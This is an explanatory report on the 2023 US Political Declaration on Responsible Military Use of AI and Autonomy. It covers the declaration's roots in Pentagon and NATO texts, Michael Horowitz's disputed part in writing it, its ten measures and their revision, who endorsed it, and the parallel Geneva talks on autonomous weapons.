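# The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and Michael Horowitz's Part in It

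## Where the declaration came from and what Horowitz did

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a short set of guidelines on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use AI. The United States announced it in The Hague in February 2023 and released a revised version that November, when other governments endorsed it. Endorsing it is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

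Armed forces that use AI must already follow international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in armed conflict. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not launch attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions before they strike. Some of these rules come from treaties that bind only the states that joined them, but the fundamental principles are customary law and bind every state, as Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks note in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a commentary on the November text. Only Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, worked on the declaration. Jenks is a law professor who advises the US Army.

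A treaty on military AI would add to those duties. States would negotiate and ratify it, and they would be legally responsible for breaching it. A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend to do. A government that ignores it risks its reputation and its partners' trust but faces no legal penalty. Steene and Jenks state that this declaration neither changes existing obligations nor adds new ones. Many states disliked the choice of a declaration because they wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed.

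The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once it is activated. Such weapons are not new and do not have to use AI in the current sense. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, can circle over an area for up to nine hours, wait for a radar signal that matches its onboard library, and dive on the source. The declaration covers much more than these weapons, since its term "military AI capabilities" also includes payroll software, promotion boards and intelligence analysis.

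### The Pentagon and NATO texts behind it

Little in the declaration was new to the Pentagon. The American Society of International Law's *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces the approach to the department's first AI strategy, of 2018, and then to five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. Those principles are one word each, with a sentence of explanation:

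- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and undergoes testing within those uses for its whole life.
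- *Governable*: engineers build in the ability to detect unintended consequences, and to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memo telling the department how to put the principles into effect. According to CNAS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), the memo called for a "trusted ecosystem" in AI. That October NATO published its own principles for the responsible use of AI in defense, which closely resemble the American ones. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022 and turned the American principles into a program of work. The Pathway was meant to support the pace of AI development as well as safety. Steene and Jenks quote its request that project teams consider AI risks from the outset "while enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs."

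The declaration's wording draws on the Pentagon's 2020 principles and NATO's version of them. Under the 2020 principles, the Pentagon takes "deliberate steps" against unintended bias. NATO's version changes these to "proactive" steps, and the November text of the declaration asks states to take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias in military AI capabilities." The declaration also keeps the sentence about switching off misbehaving systems, with few changes. Both passages were in official use before Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022, which bears on who wrote the declaration.

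### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

The last of the source texts is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and Hicks approved the update on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration appeared. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any weapon. Every design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and certain weapons must pass an additional review by some of the department's most senior officials.

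Whether a weapon needs that review depends on its intended use. Cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether. Among the weapons it does cover, four groups follow the ordinary acquisition rules and skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles;
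- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The first decision comes before formal development, roughly when a program moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. Three officials must agree: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify seven points. For example, the design must allow for human judgment, and the weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get the operator's input. The program must also have plans for realistic testing, and lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.

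The second decision comes before fielding, which means operational use, not trials or exercises. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the reviewers look at results instead of plans. They need evidence that tests under realistic conditions have assessed the weapon's reliability, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and that its operators are adequately trained. A full legal review must also be complete. At both stages, a working group from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices supports the reviewers. The project stops if the reviewers refuse approval. If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it must go through both stages again.

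Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need." Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the waiver and noted that a Pentagon spokesperson had reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. At a briefing for civil society on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official would not say whether that had changed. The written requirements are demanding, but outsiders had no case from which to judge how the review works.

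Horowitz ran the office in charge of the update and publicly explained it several times. In May 2022 he called it "an opportune time" to revisit the directive after a decade of advances in machine learning, according to Air Force Times' *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says* (2022). The trade outlet DefenseScoop reported that, as the work began, he told another audience that the department had neither its AI ethics principles nor its Chief Digital and AI Office in 2012. He gave his fullest explanation in a January 2024 interview published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said the revision was mostly "a good governance move." He also said that outsiders suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement," while some people inside it believed that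 the directive prohibited autonomous weapons.

Some officers did misunderstand the policy. Gregory Allen, who conducted that interview, had collected examples two years earlier in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. An Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said in 2021 that policy required him to keep a human in the decision to fire. A four-star general said much the same about lethal force against people. No such rule existed, and the directive expressly exempted from senior review some of the defensive uses that concerned the colonel.

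Horowitz told reporters on the day of the release that the update was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Kahn (2023), writing from outside the Pentagon, reached the same conclusion in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. The main additions were the working group, duties for offices that had not existed in 2012, and an explicit link between the AI principles and weapons that use AI. That link brought the Pentagon's general AI ethics and weapons policy together in a single text, and the declaration offered other governments a similar combination.

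### The launch in The Hague

The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea on 15 and 16 February 2023. The summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit produced two documents, neither of which was a treaty.

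Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the American declaration on the second day. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to Toby Sterling of Reuters. She described the US approach as "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should adopt AI for its benefits while paying attention to safe behavior and the law of war. The February text contained twelve sets of best practices. At first no state except the United States endorsed it, and Washington had still announced no others by the end of October.

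The other document came from the summit as a whole. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, mostly phrased as "we recognise," "we stress" and "we invite." It is open to companies, universities and civil society as well as governments. The signatories accept that AI will change military operations in ways they cannot fully foresee. They say they will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and they promise to continue discussions. It has little practical detail. It does not contain the word "weapon" or any counterpart to the declaration's provisions on legal reviews, oversight by senior officials or the ability to shut a system down.

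The declaration is addressed only to states and sets out what their defense ministries should do. The REAIM summit's Call to Action invites states to develop national frameworks and principles, and Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra treated the American declaration as a reply to it. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) thanked the United States for "its initiative to work on norms and principles."

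China backed the Call to Action but did not endorse the declaration. It is on the official list of signatories to the Call to Action (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The list has 57 names, although Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 countries, as did Sterling (2023) in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Russia, which was not invited to the summit, is not on the list, nor are India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa. In the January 2024 interview, Allen noted that neither China nor Russia had signed up to the declaration, and Horowitz answered that Washington hoped all countries would.

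### Horowitz's posts

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs Perry World House, a center for global policy. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) introduced the idea of "adoption capacity," an armed force's ability to put new technologies and tactics to use. He worked at the Pentagon on a fellowship in 2013. Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, later set up an office to speed the adoption of new technology, and Horowitz's research made him a natural choice to run it.

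Horowitz joined the Department of Defense in April 2022 as the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which dealt with AI and autonomy, hypersonic missiles, directed energy and biotechnology. The department later merged the office with the Force Development Office, whose staff worked on budgets and planning guidance. The merger created a new, higher post, deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. Horowitz announced on 11 July 2023 that he had taken the post, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in *Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve in new Department of Defense role* (2023).

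Horowitz was therefore still an office director in February 2023. Breaking Defense gave him that title on 25 January, and under the directive of the same date, requests for senior review go to "the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office." Some university pages don't separate his two jobs. Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*, for example, lists him as deputy assistant secretary for all of 2022 to 2024.

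Horowitz left the Pentagon in 2024 and returned to the University of Pennsylvania. The DefenseScoop article *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*, published the week he left, credited him with "a major role" in revising Directive 3000.09.

### Who wrote the declaration

The claim that Horowitz wrote the declaration comes from his own university. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile of him published after his return, says the declaration "was written by Michael C. Horowitz" and that he was deputy assistant secretary at the time. The date implied for that post is off by five months. The error doesn't disprove his authorship, but it suggests that nobody checked the passage against the record, and a university has an interest in giving a generous account of its professor's public service.

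Horowitz himself has been more modest. When Allen described the declaration in the CSIS interview as a sort of collaboration between the Defense and State Departments, Horowitz called it "really a collaboration, I think, throughout the U.S. government." Steene and Jenks spread the credit further, to "a number of individuals, civilian, and military" in the two departments, "along with allies and partners," without naming anyone. Steene's account carries weight because he worked on the declaration in the same policy directorate as Horowitz. The Department of Defense's official biography, *Michael C. Horowitz*, does not mention the declaration.

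These accounts can be partly reconciled. Steene and Jenks were writing in November 2023 about the revised text, which other governments had helped shape, and one person could still have drafted most of the February version. Officials also tend to share credit in public, whatever happened in private. But much of the language was inherited, and the State Department issued the document. Horowitz was most likely among the main contributors on the Pentagon side, because his office was responsible for autonomy policy, had just finished the directive, and handled how the department's AI policy related to the rest of the government's. This is an inference from his position, since no published draft or drafting history shows which sentences he wrote.

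Horowitz's part in promoting the declaration is better documented, though unevenly. The clearest example is a CSIS event on 9 January 2024, which Breaking Defense covered the same day in *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy*. There he presented the declaration as part of a "through line" from the Pentagon's internal rules to its foreign policy, said that 51 countries, including the United States, had joined, and disclosed plans for the endorsing states to meet in the first half of the year. The evidence for 2023 is vaguer. He told The Daily Pennsylvanian that he had worked closely with the State Department, the National Security Council and representatives of other countries, but the article does not name the countries or connect this work to the declaration.

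## What the text asks of states and how it was revised

The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long. It contains a paragraph of general principles, then ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a note on what "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" mean. Every measure is worded as something states "should" do, and most include a word such as "appropriate" or "relevant" that lets each government set its own standard. Steene and Jenks explain many of these words in their commentary, which is the closest thing to a drafter's reading because Steene worked on the declaration. Other endorsing states are free to read the text differently.

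### Law and senior oversight: measures A, B and C

Under Measure A, which sets no deadline, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles. A defense ministry would have to write the principles into its policy and assign specific offices to apply them.

Under measure B, states take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews," to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully. In a legal review, military lawyers examine whether forces can use a system within the law. Steene and Jenks treat such reviews as one option, alongside training in the law of armed conflict and procedures for reporting violations, so a ministry could choose other steps. Measure B also says that states should "consider" using AI to protect civilians better than the law requires, so a ministry can follow the measure even if it considers this and decides against it.

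Measure C requires senior officials to oversee AI with "high-consequence applications." The text doesn't define that phrase or specify how senior the officials must be. Steene and Jenks cite the two-stage review in Directive 3000.09 as an example, but a much lighter procedure would also fit the wording. They also point out that measure C covers development and deployment, while measures B, E and G cover use. Senior officials could therefore approve a system and have no further duty under measure C to monitor how commanders use it.

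### People and bias: measures D, E and G

Measure D asks states to minimize "unintended bias." A ministry would have to look for skewed results, by race or religion for example, and correct them. Steene and Jenks say "unintended" is there because armed forces sometimes want a bias. An army short of air defense officers might build a promotion tool that favors them. The measure uses the word "minimize" because no one can eliminate unintended bias completely.

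Measure E says "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care." Different people often build, deploy and use a system, so the ministry must work out who is responsible for what. Steene and Jenks say appropriate care includes obeying the law of armed conflict, but they set no other minimum for people who use AI.

Measure G covers training for the people who operate a system and those who approve its use. They should understand its limits well enough to judge when to rely on it and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

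Some evidence on whether military training helps with this comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. For comparison, the researchers used data from a 2022 survey in nine countries that included the same task, taking the 702 people who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

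In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Young members of the public changed theirs about as often in both cases.

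These results fit the idea that training works but don't prove it. West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful to begin with, and the two surveys were three years apart. Background in AI did not predict who made the error, which makes it harder to credit lessons about AI in particular. The cadets were volunteers in a short exercise, not officers in combat. Horowitz had also promoted the declaration while in office, before he tested an assumption behind it.

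The study also exposes a gap in measure G, which names automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice. Some of them may have trusted their first answer. This error can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. A ministry that wants useful training would have to expose its officers to both correct and incorrect recommendations and record how often they make each kind of mistake.

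### Records, engineering and testing: measures F, H, I and J

Measure F requires records of a system's data sources, methods and design that "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. A ministry that buys software from a company would need a contract giving its staff access to those records. Steene and Jenks say the measure does not require access for anyone outside the defense establishment, which leaves out the press and, in most countries, parliament.

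Under measure H, each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses," and under measure I, the ministry should test it within those uses throughout its life. Engineers cannot test a system properly if nobody has decided what it is for. Testing should be "appropriate and rigorous," which Steene and Jenks interpret to mean that tests should be harder when a failure would have worse consequences. If a system continues to learn after delivery, the ministry should also check that its critical safety features still work.

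Under Measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The same sliding scale applies to these safeguards. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct faster than a human controller could react.

### The six commitments

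After the measures comes a list of what endorsing states "will" do:

- apply the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures;
- support other efforts to keep military AI lawful and responsible;
- continue discussions with one another;
- promote the measures in practice, and refine or add to them;
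- encourage other countries to take them up, including in other forums.

Only the second commitment would give outsiders regular evidence of what a state has done. Each state decides what information is appropriate to release, and the text sets no format or schedule for the reports and names no body to collect them.

### An invented example

Suppose an army buys software that scans drone video and radio signals and sends a commander a ranked list of vehicles to attack. The commander accepts or rejects each recommendation. The developer trained the software on a desert war in which fighters drove pickup trucks and few civilians did. When the army then uses it in a farming region where most families own a pickup, the software ranks farmers' trucks as military targets.

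Measure H gives the ministry its first chance to catch the fault. If the approved use is "finding military vehicles in desert terrain," the new deployment is clearly outside it. If the approved use is "finding military vehicles," the ministry has to rely on measure I, and the tests will reveal the problem only if they include farmland. Lawyers reviewing the software under measure B might also question its use on farmland. Once the software is in the field, a commander trained under measure G might become suspicious of a list full of farm trucks, and measure J would let the army switch the software off. Auditors could then use the records kept under measure F to trace the error to the training footage.

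Other problems are harder to catch. The commander might approve forty recommendations an hour without really looking at them. Measures E and G are relevant, but neither sets a minimum time for a decision. Or senior officers who want more targets might lower the confidence score at which the software recommends an attack. The software would make more mistakes but still work as they intended, so the provisions on "unintended" bias and behavior would be little help. Measure C does not cover use, so the main restraint left would be measure B and the law it refers to. Something similar may have happened in Gaza with Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues conclude from press reporting that its use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted.

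Outsiders could check very little of this. The state's endorsement is public, and the ministry might publish its AI policy or describe its legal reviews. The approved use, test results and training data would probably stay secret. After an attack on a farmer's truck, journalists might find out who died but never learn whether software had recommended the target.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

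The February text had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. Ten became the measures of the November text, one moved to the commitments, and one was dropped.

| February practice | November text | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawful use | B | "Effective" steps became "appropriate" steps; "only" dropped from "will only be used"; sentence on protecting civilians added |
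| 2. Human control over nuclear decisions | None | Deleted |
| 3. Senior oversight | C | "All" dropped before high-consequence AI; "effectively and appropriately" added |
| 4. Principles for military AI | A | "Publish" dropped |
| 5. Care by personnel | E | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" deleted |
| 6. Unintended bias | D | "Deliberate" steps became "proactive" steps |
| 7. Auditable design records | F | Transparency added; audience restricted to defense personnel |
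| 8. Training | G | Automation bias added |
| 9. Well-defined uses | H | None |
| 10. Testing | I | Monitoring of self-learning systems became an example of what to do |
| 11. Detection and shutdown | J | Both abilities became examples of safeguards; "serious" dropped before "failures" |
| 12. Continued discussions | Commitments | Moved; sentence on exports deleted |

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024), a researcher at the think tank CNAS, considered all the revisions improvements or very minor, apart from the loss of the nuclear sentence. He argued that the "proactive" steps show that states should deal with bias before it appears, and that adding transparency to auditability strengthened the commitment. The second claim is only partly right, because the February text of measure F did not say who should be able to audit the records, while the November text limits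 this to a state's own defense staff.

The six commitments in the November text include continuing discussions and promoting the practices, so Depp's claim that the new version "completely abandoned" a commitment to do both is mistaken. The new version did drop the February request that states discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI.

He did not mention the removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment," the phrase at the center of Directive 3000.09. The November text still refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control" and to "context-informed judgments" by trained personnel, but it no longer specifies any level of human judgment for using a weapon. Steene and Jenks don't explain the deletion either. Several smaller edits also weakened the text, including the removal of "only," "all" and "publish." The opening paragraph, however, is now stronger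 because it requires military AI to comply with international law in general. In the February version, in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), that paragraph mentioned only humanitarian law.

### Is the wording too vague?

Critics called the declaration vague from the start. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) objected that the February text did not specify how much human oversight AI weapons need. The November text is even less specific about this because it omits the phrase about human judgment.

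The best defense of the word "appropriate" is that the declaration has to cover payroll software as well as weapons. A single fixed standard would be either absurdly strict for payroll or dangerously loose for a missile. "Appropriate" lets the standard rise with the risk, as Steene and Jenks explain for measures I and J.

In the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, accepts the idea of a sliding scale but says engineers will need it in measurable terms. "Unintended behavior" is a difficult trigger for a shutdown because a system can degrade for many reasons and by small degrees. In Nasu's example, users can tolerate a good deal of decline in how well a building-mapping drone avoids obstacles, but there is a case for immediately stopping a swarm of grenade-carrying drones if it becomes even slightly worse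 at telling fighters from civilians.

The declaration covers a wide range of systems, which explains why it has no single test standard, but the drafters could still have defined "high-consequence" or set minimum requirements for weapons. Directive 3000.09 also relies on the word "appropriate," but it names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must verify. The declaration lacks that kind of detail, so two ministries could both claim to follow it even if one ran months of realistic trials and the other only signed a form.

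### The nuclear sentence

The February text asked states to keep humans involved in and in control of every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This covers the decision to launch, as well as the use of software to inform a president whether an attack is under way or to transmit the launch order. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* called the inclusion of the commitment the "one significant innovation" in a text otherwise based on Pentagon and NATO documents.

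The November version omitted the sentence. According to Depp, many of the states that signed did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may not want to endorse rules for using them responsibly. Depp does not name the governments or cite a record of the negotiations, but the Blueprint for Action adopted at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, supports the explanation. It includes nearly the same sentence but adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024).

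The deletion did not change American policy. In the January 2024 CSIS interview, Horowitz said military leaders had long implied the United States would not rely on AI for nuclear command and control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, had since made human involvement official policy. He invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment and said he could not comment on whether China or Russia had given any sign of doing so.

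Depp wanted the United States to pursue the idea instead at the regular meetings on nuclear issues held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia). These states have the most influence over nuclear rules, and non-nuclear states would not need to endorse anything. He expected resistance, particularly from Russia. If Russia and China refused, the other three could press them by seeking support for their own 2022 statement from the rest of the NPT's members. He also wanted commitments from India, Pakistan and Israel.

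China eventually endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in direct talks with Washington. About 60 countries adopted the Seoul Blueprint, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement is narrower than the February sentence because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform and execute it. An AI warning system could wrongly report an incoming attack without contradicting the statement,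 as long as a human decided how to respond.

By July 2026, all five permanent members, India and Pakistan had made some statement in favor of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American position that May and kept the words "informing and executing." But the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions, and the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* a broader understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how it would work.

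The NPT has not offered an easier route, since its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Horowitz's center, Perry World House, announced a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. It suggested that agreement might be easier on such measures than on other questions about AI or nuclear arms.

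## Winning endorsements and the dispute over a binding treaty

The United States remained the declaration's only public backer until 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements during a visit to London. By then, Washington had revised the text because so few states would back the first version, as Palayer and Bruun (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Dropping the nuclear sentence was one of the main concessions.

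The number of endorsing states rose quickly and then slowed:

- 1 November 2023: 31 or 32. Steene and Jenks give 32, but Harris spoke of 31 nations, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. The gap may depend on whether one counts the United States.
- 13 November 2023: 46, meaning the United States and the 45 governments listed in the State Department's announcement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.
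- 22 November 2023: 47, in a Pentagon news item carried by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base.
- 9 January 2024: 51 including the United States, the figure Horowitz gave at CSIS.
- 19 March 2024: 54, according to the law firm summary Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).
- End of December 2024: 58, according to Palayer and Bruun.

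Nearly four-fifths of the 58 endorsing states had joined within two weeks of Harris's speech, and only four joined in the last nine months of 2024. That count is still the most recent, and no government appears to have joined or publicly withdrawn since.

### Who endorsed and who stayed out

The State Department's list had 45 governments, 36 of them European if one includes Armenia, Cyprus, Georgia and Türkiye. Twenty-eight were NATO members, and the only allies missing were Norway and Poland. The nine non-European governments were Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. None were from Latin America or South Asia.

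The range of endorsers widened a little over the winter. Breaking Defense reported that Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine had joined by March 2024, and Depp also mentions the Dominican Republic. Horowitz said in January that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects," and a State Department official repeated the phrase to Breaking Defense in March. Libya, Malawi and Singapore fit that description, but the United States and its NATO allies made up 29 of the first 46 endorsers.

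China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea had not endorsed the declaration by March 2024, nor had most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Accounts differ on Israel. It is not on the November 2023 list, and Depp wrote in March 2024 that it had not signed, so if it did endorse the declaration, it did so later. In March 2024, the United States, Britain and France were therefore the only endorsers among the nine nuclear-armed states.

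DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* guessed that Israel and Ukraine had not endorsed the declaration because both were using AI in wars. Ukraine endorsed it later, while still fighting, which counts against that explanation. The same article suggested that China and Russia objected more to who had written the declaration than to its contents. This is plausible for China. It had accepted the Call to Action in The Hague, and in the same week as Harris's speech it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI safety from a British summit. China was evidently willing to sign voluntary statements about AI when the United States was not the sponsor.

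### Could any state sign?

In January 2024 Horowitz said yes, including for Russia and China. "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work," he said of the Pentagon's own directive, since commanders need to trust what they use. He extended the point to other countries, describing the declaration's norms as good governance that any military should want. He added that nobody benefits from systems that behave unpredictably and raise the risk of miscalculation.

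This works well for testing, training and the ability to switch a system off. It works less well for protecting civilians, because a weapon can hit exactly what its commander intends and still break the law, and better engineering would not prevent that. In the same interview, Allen remarked that a force that deliberately bombs hospitals with remotely piloted weapons would presumably do the same with autonomous ones. Horowitz said that if Russia fielded an autonomous weapon, American concern would probably be about how Russia was fighting, not about autonomy as such. Self-interest can also lead an army that fears it is losing to field a half-tested weapon, because waiting looks more dangerous.

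Depp supported the declaration but wrote that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm" and does little to change what they do. He wanted the United States to seek support from undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The Philippines was a priority because the United States might want to base autonomous systems there, and Norway was one because allied forces have to be able to operate together.

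Together, the two arguments pose a problem for the declaration. If its measures serve every military's interest, armies should adopt them without being asked, and if they don't, the states that most need restraining have little reason to sign. The best reply is that armies can misjudge their own interest, or know too little about AI to recognize it. The State Department official told Breaking Defense that less wealthy countries could use the process to "get ahead of the issue" before they invest in military AI. Malawi, for example, may have had no existing norm to write down.

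Depp's objection is much harder to answer in the case of NATO members, because the alliance had published very similar principles two years earlier. The objection would be weaker if a defense ministry had endorsed the declaration and then created a legal review or training course it had not already planned. The number of endorsements is not evidence of such changes.

### The complaint that it isn't binding

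Many critics object to the declaration's form as much as to its wording, since a new government can lose interest in it without having to withdraw from anything. In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI whose main practical step was to schedule three days of informal talks. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's 2026 SIPRI chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Three months earlier Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality," as Hiebert recalls in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Neither act breaches a particular measure of the declaration, but both suggest that a predecessor's political commitment only weakly restrains a new government.

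A treaty would bind a country's later governments until they formally withdrew, but only if the country had joined. Because the Biden administration also opposed a treaty, the United States' realistic alternative to the declaration in 2023 was probably no international commitment. That is a reasonable defense of what the United States did, but it is less persuasive as advice to the many governments that were prepared to accept legal limits.

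### The talks in Geneva

The treaty those governments want would deal with a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support.

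The group has agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. It has not agreed on a definition. In 2025 states were still arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal." Most wanted to drop it because a weapon that only injures people or destroys property raises similar problems, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it.

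Support has grown for two-tier rules, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and put limits on all others. Those limits are disputed. New Zealand, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), among others, want to bar autonomous weapons from areas where civilians are present and to allow them to target only objects, never people. Palayer and Bruun report that Britain, Germany and Israel reject such categorical rules and argue that what the law requires depends on the circumstances.

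The United States would rather spell out existing law than add to it. In May 2023 it proposed draft articles with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles covered prohibited weapons, the protection of civilians and accountability, and drew on conclusions the group had already accepted, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The group did not adopt them. Of the six partners, all but Poland had endorsed the declaration by that November.

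The two camps differ most clearly over a phrase in the group's draft, "context-appropriate human control and judgment," which most states like. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States regards control and judgment as useful ways of complying with the law, but not as legal duties in themselves. An attack without that control that strikes only soldiers would therefore be unlawful on Austria's reading but could be lawful on the American one.

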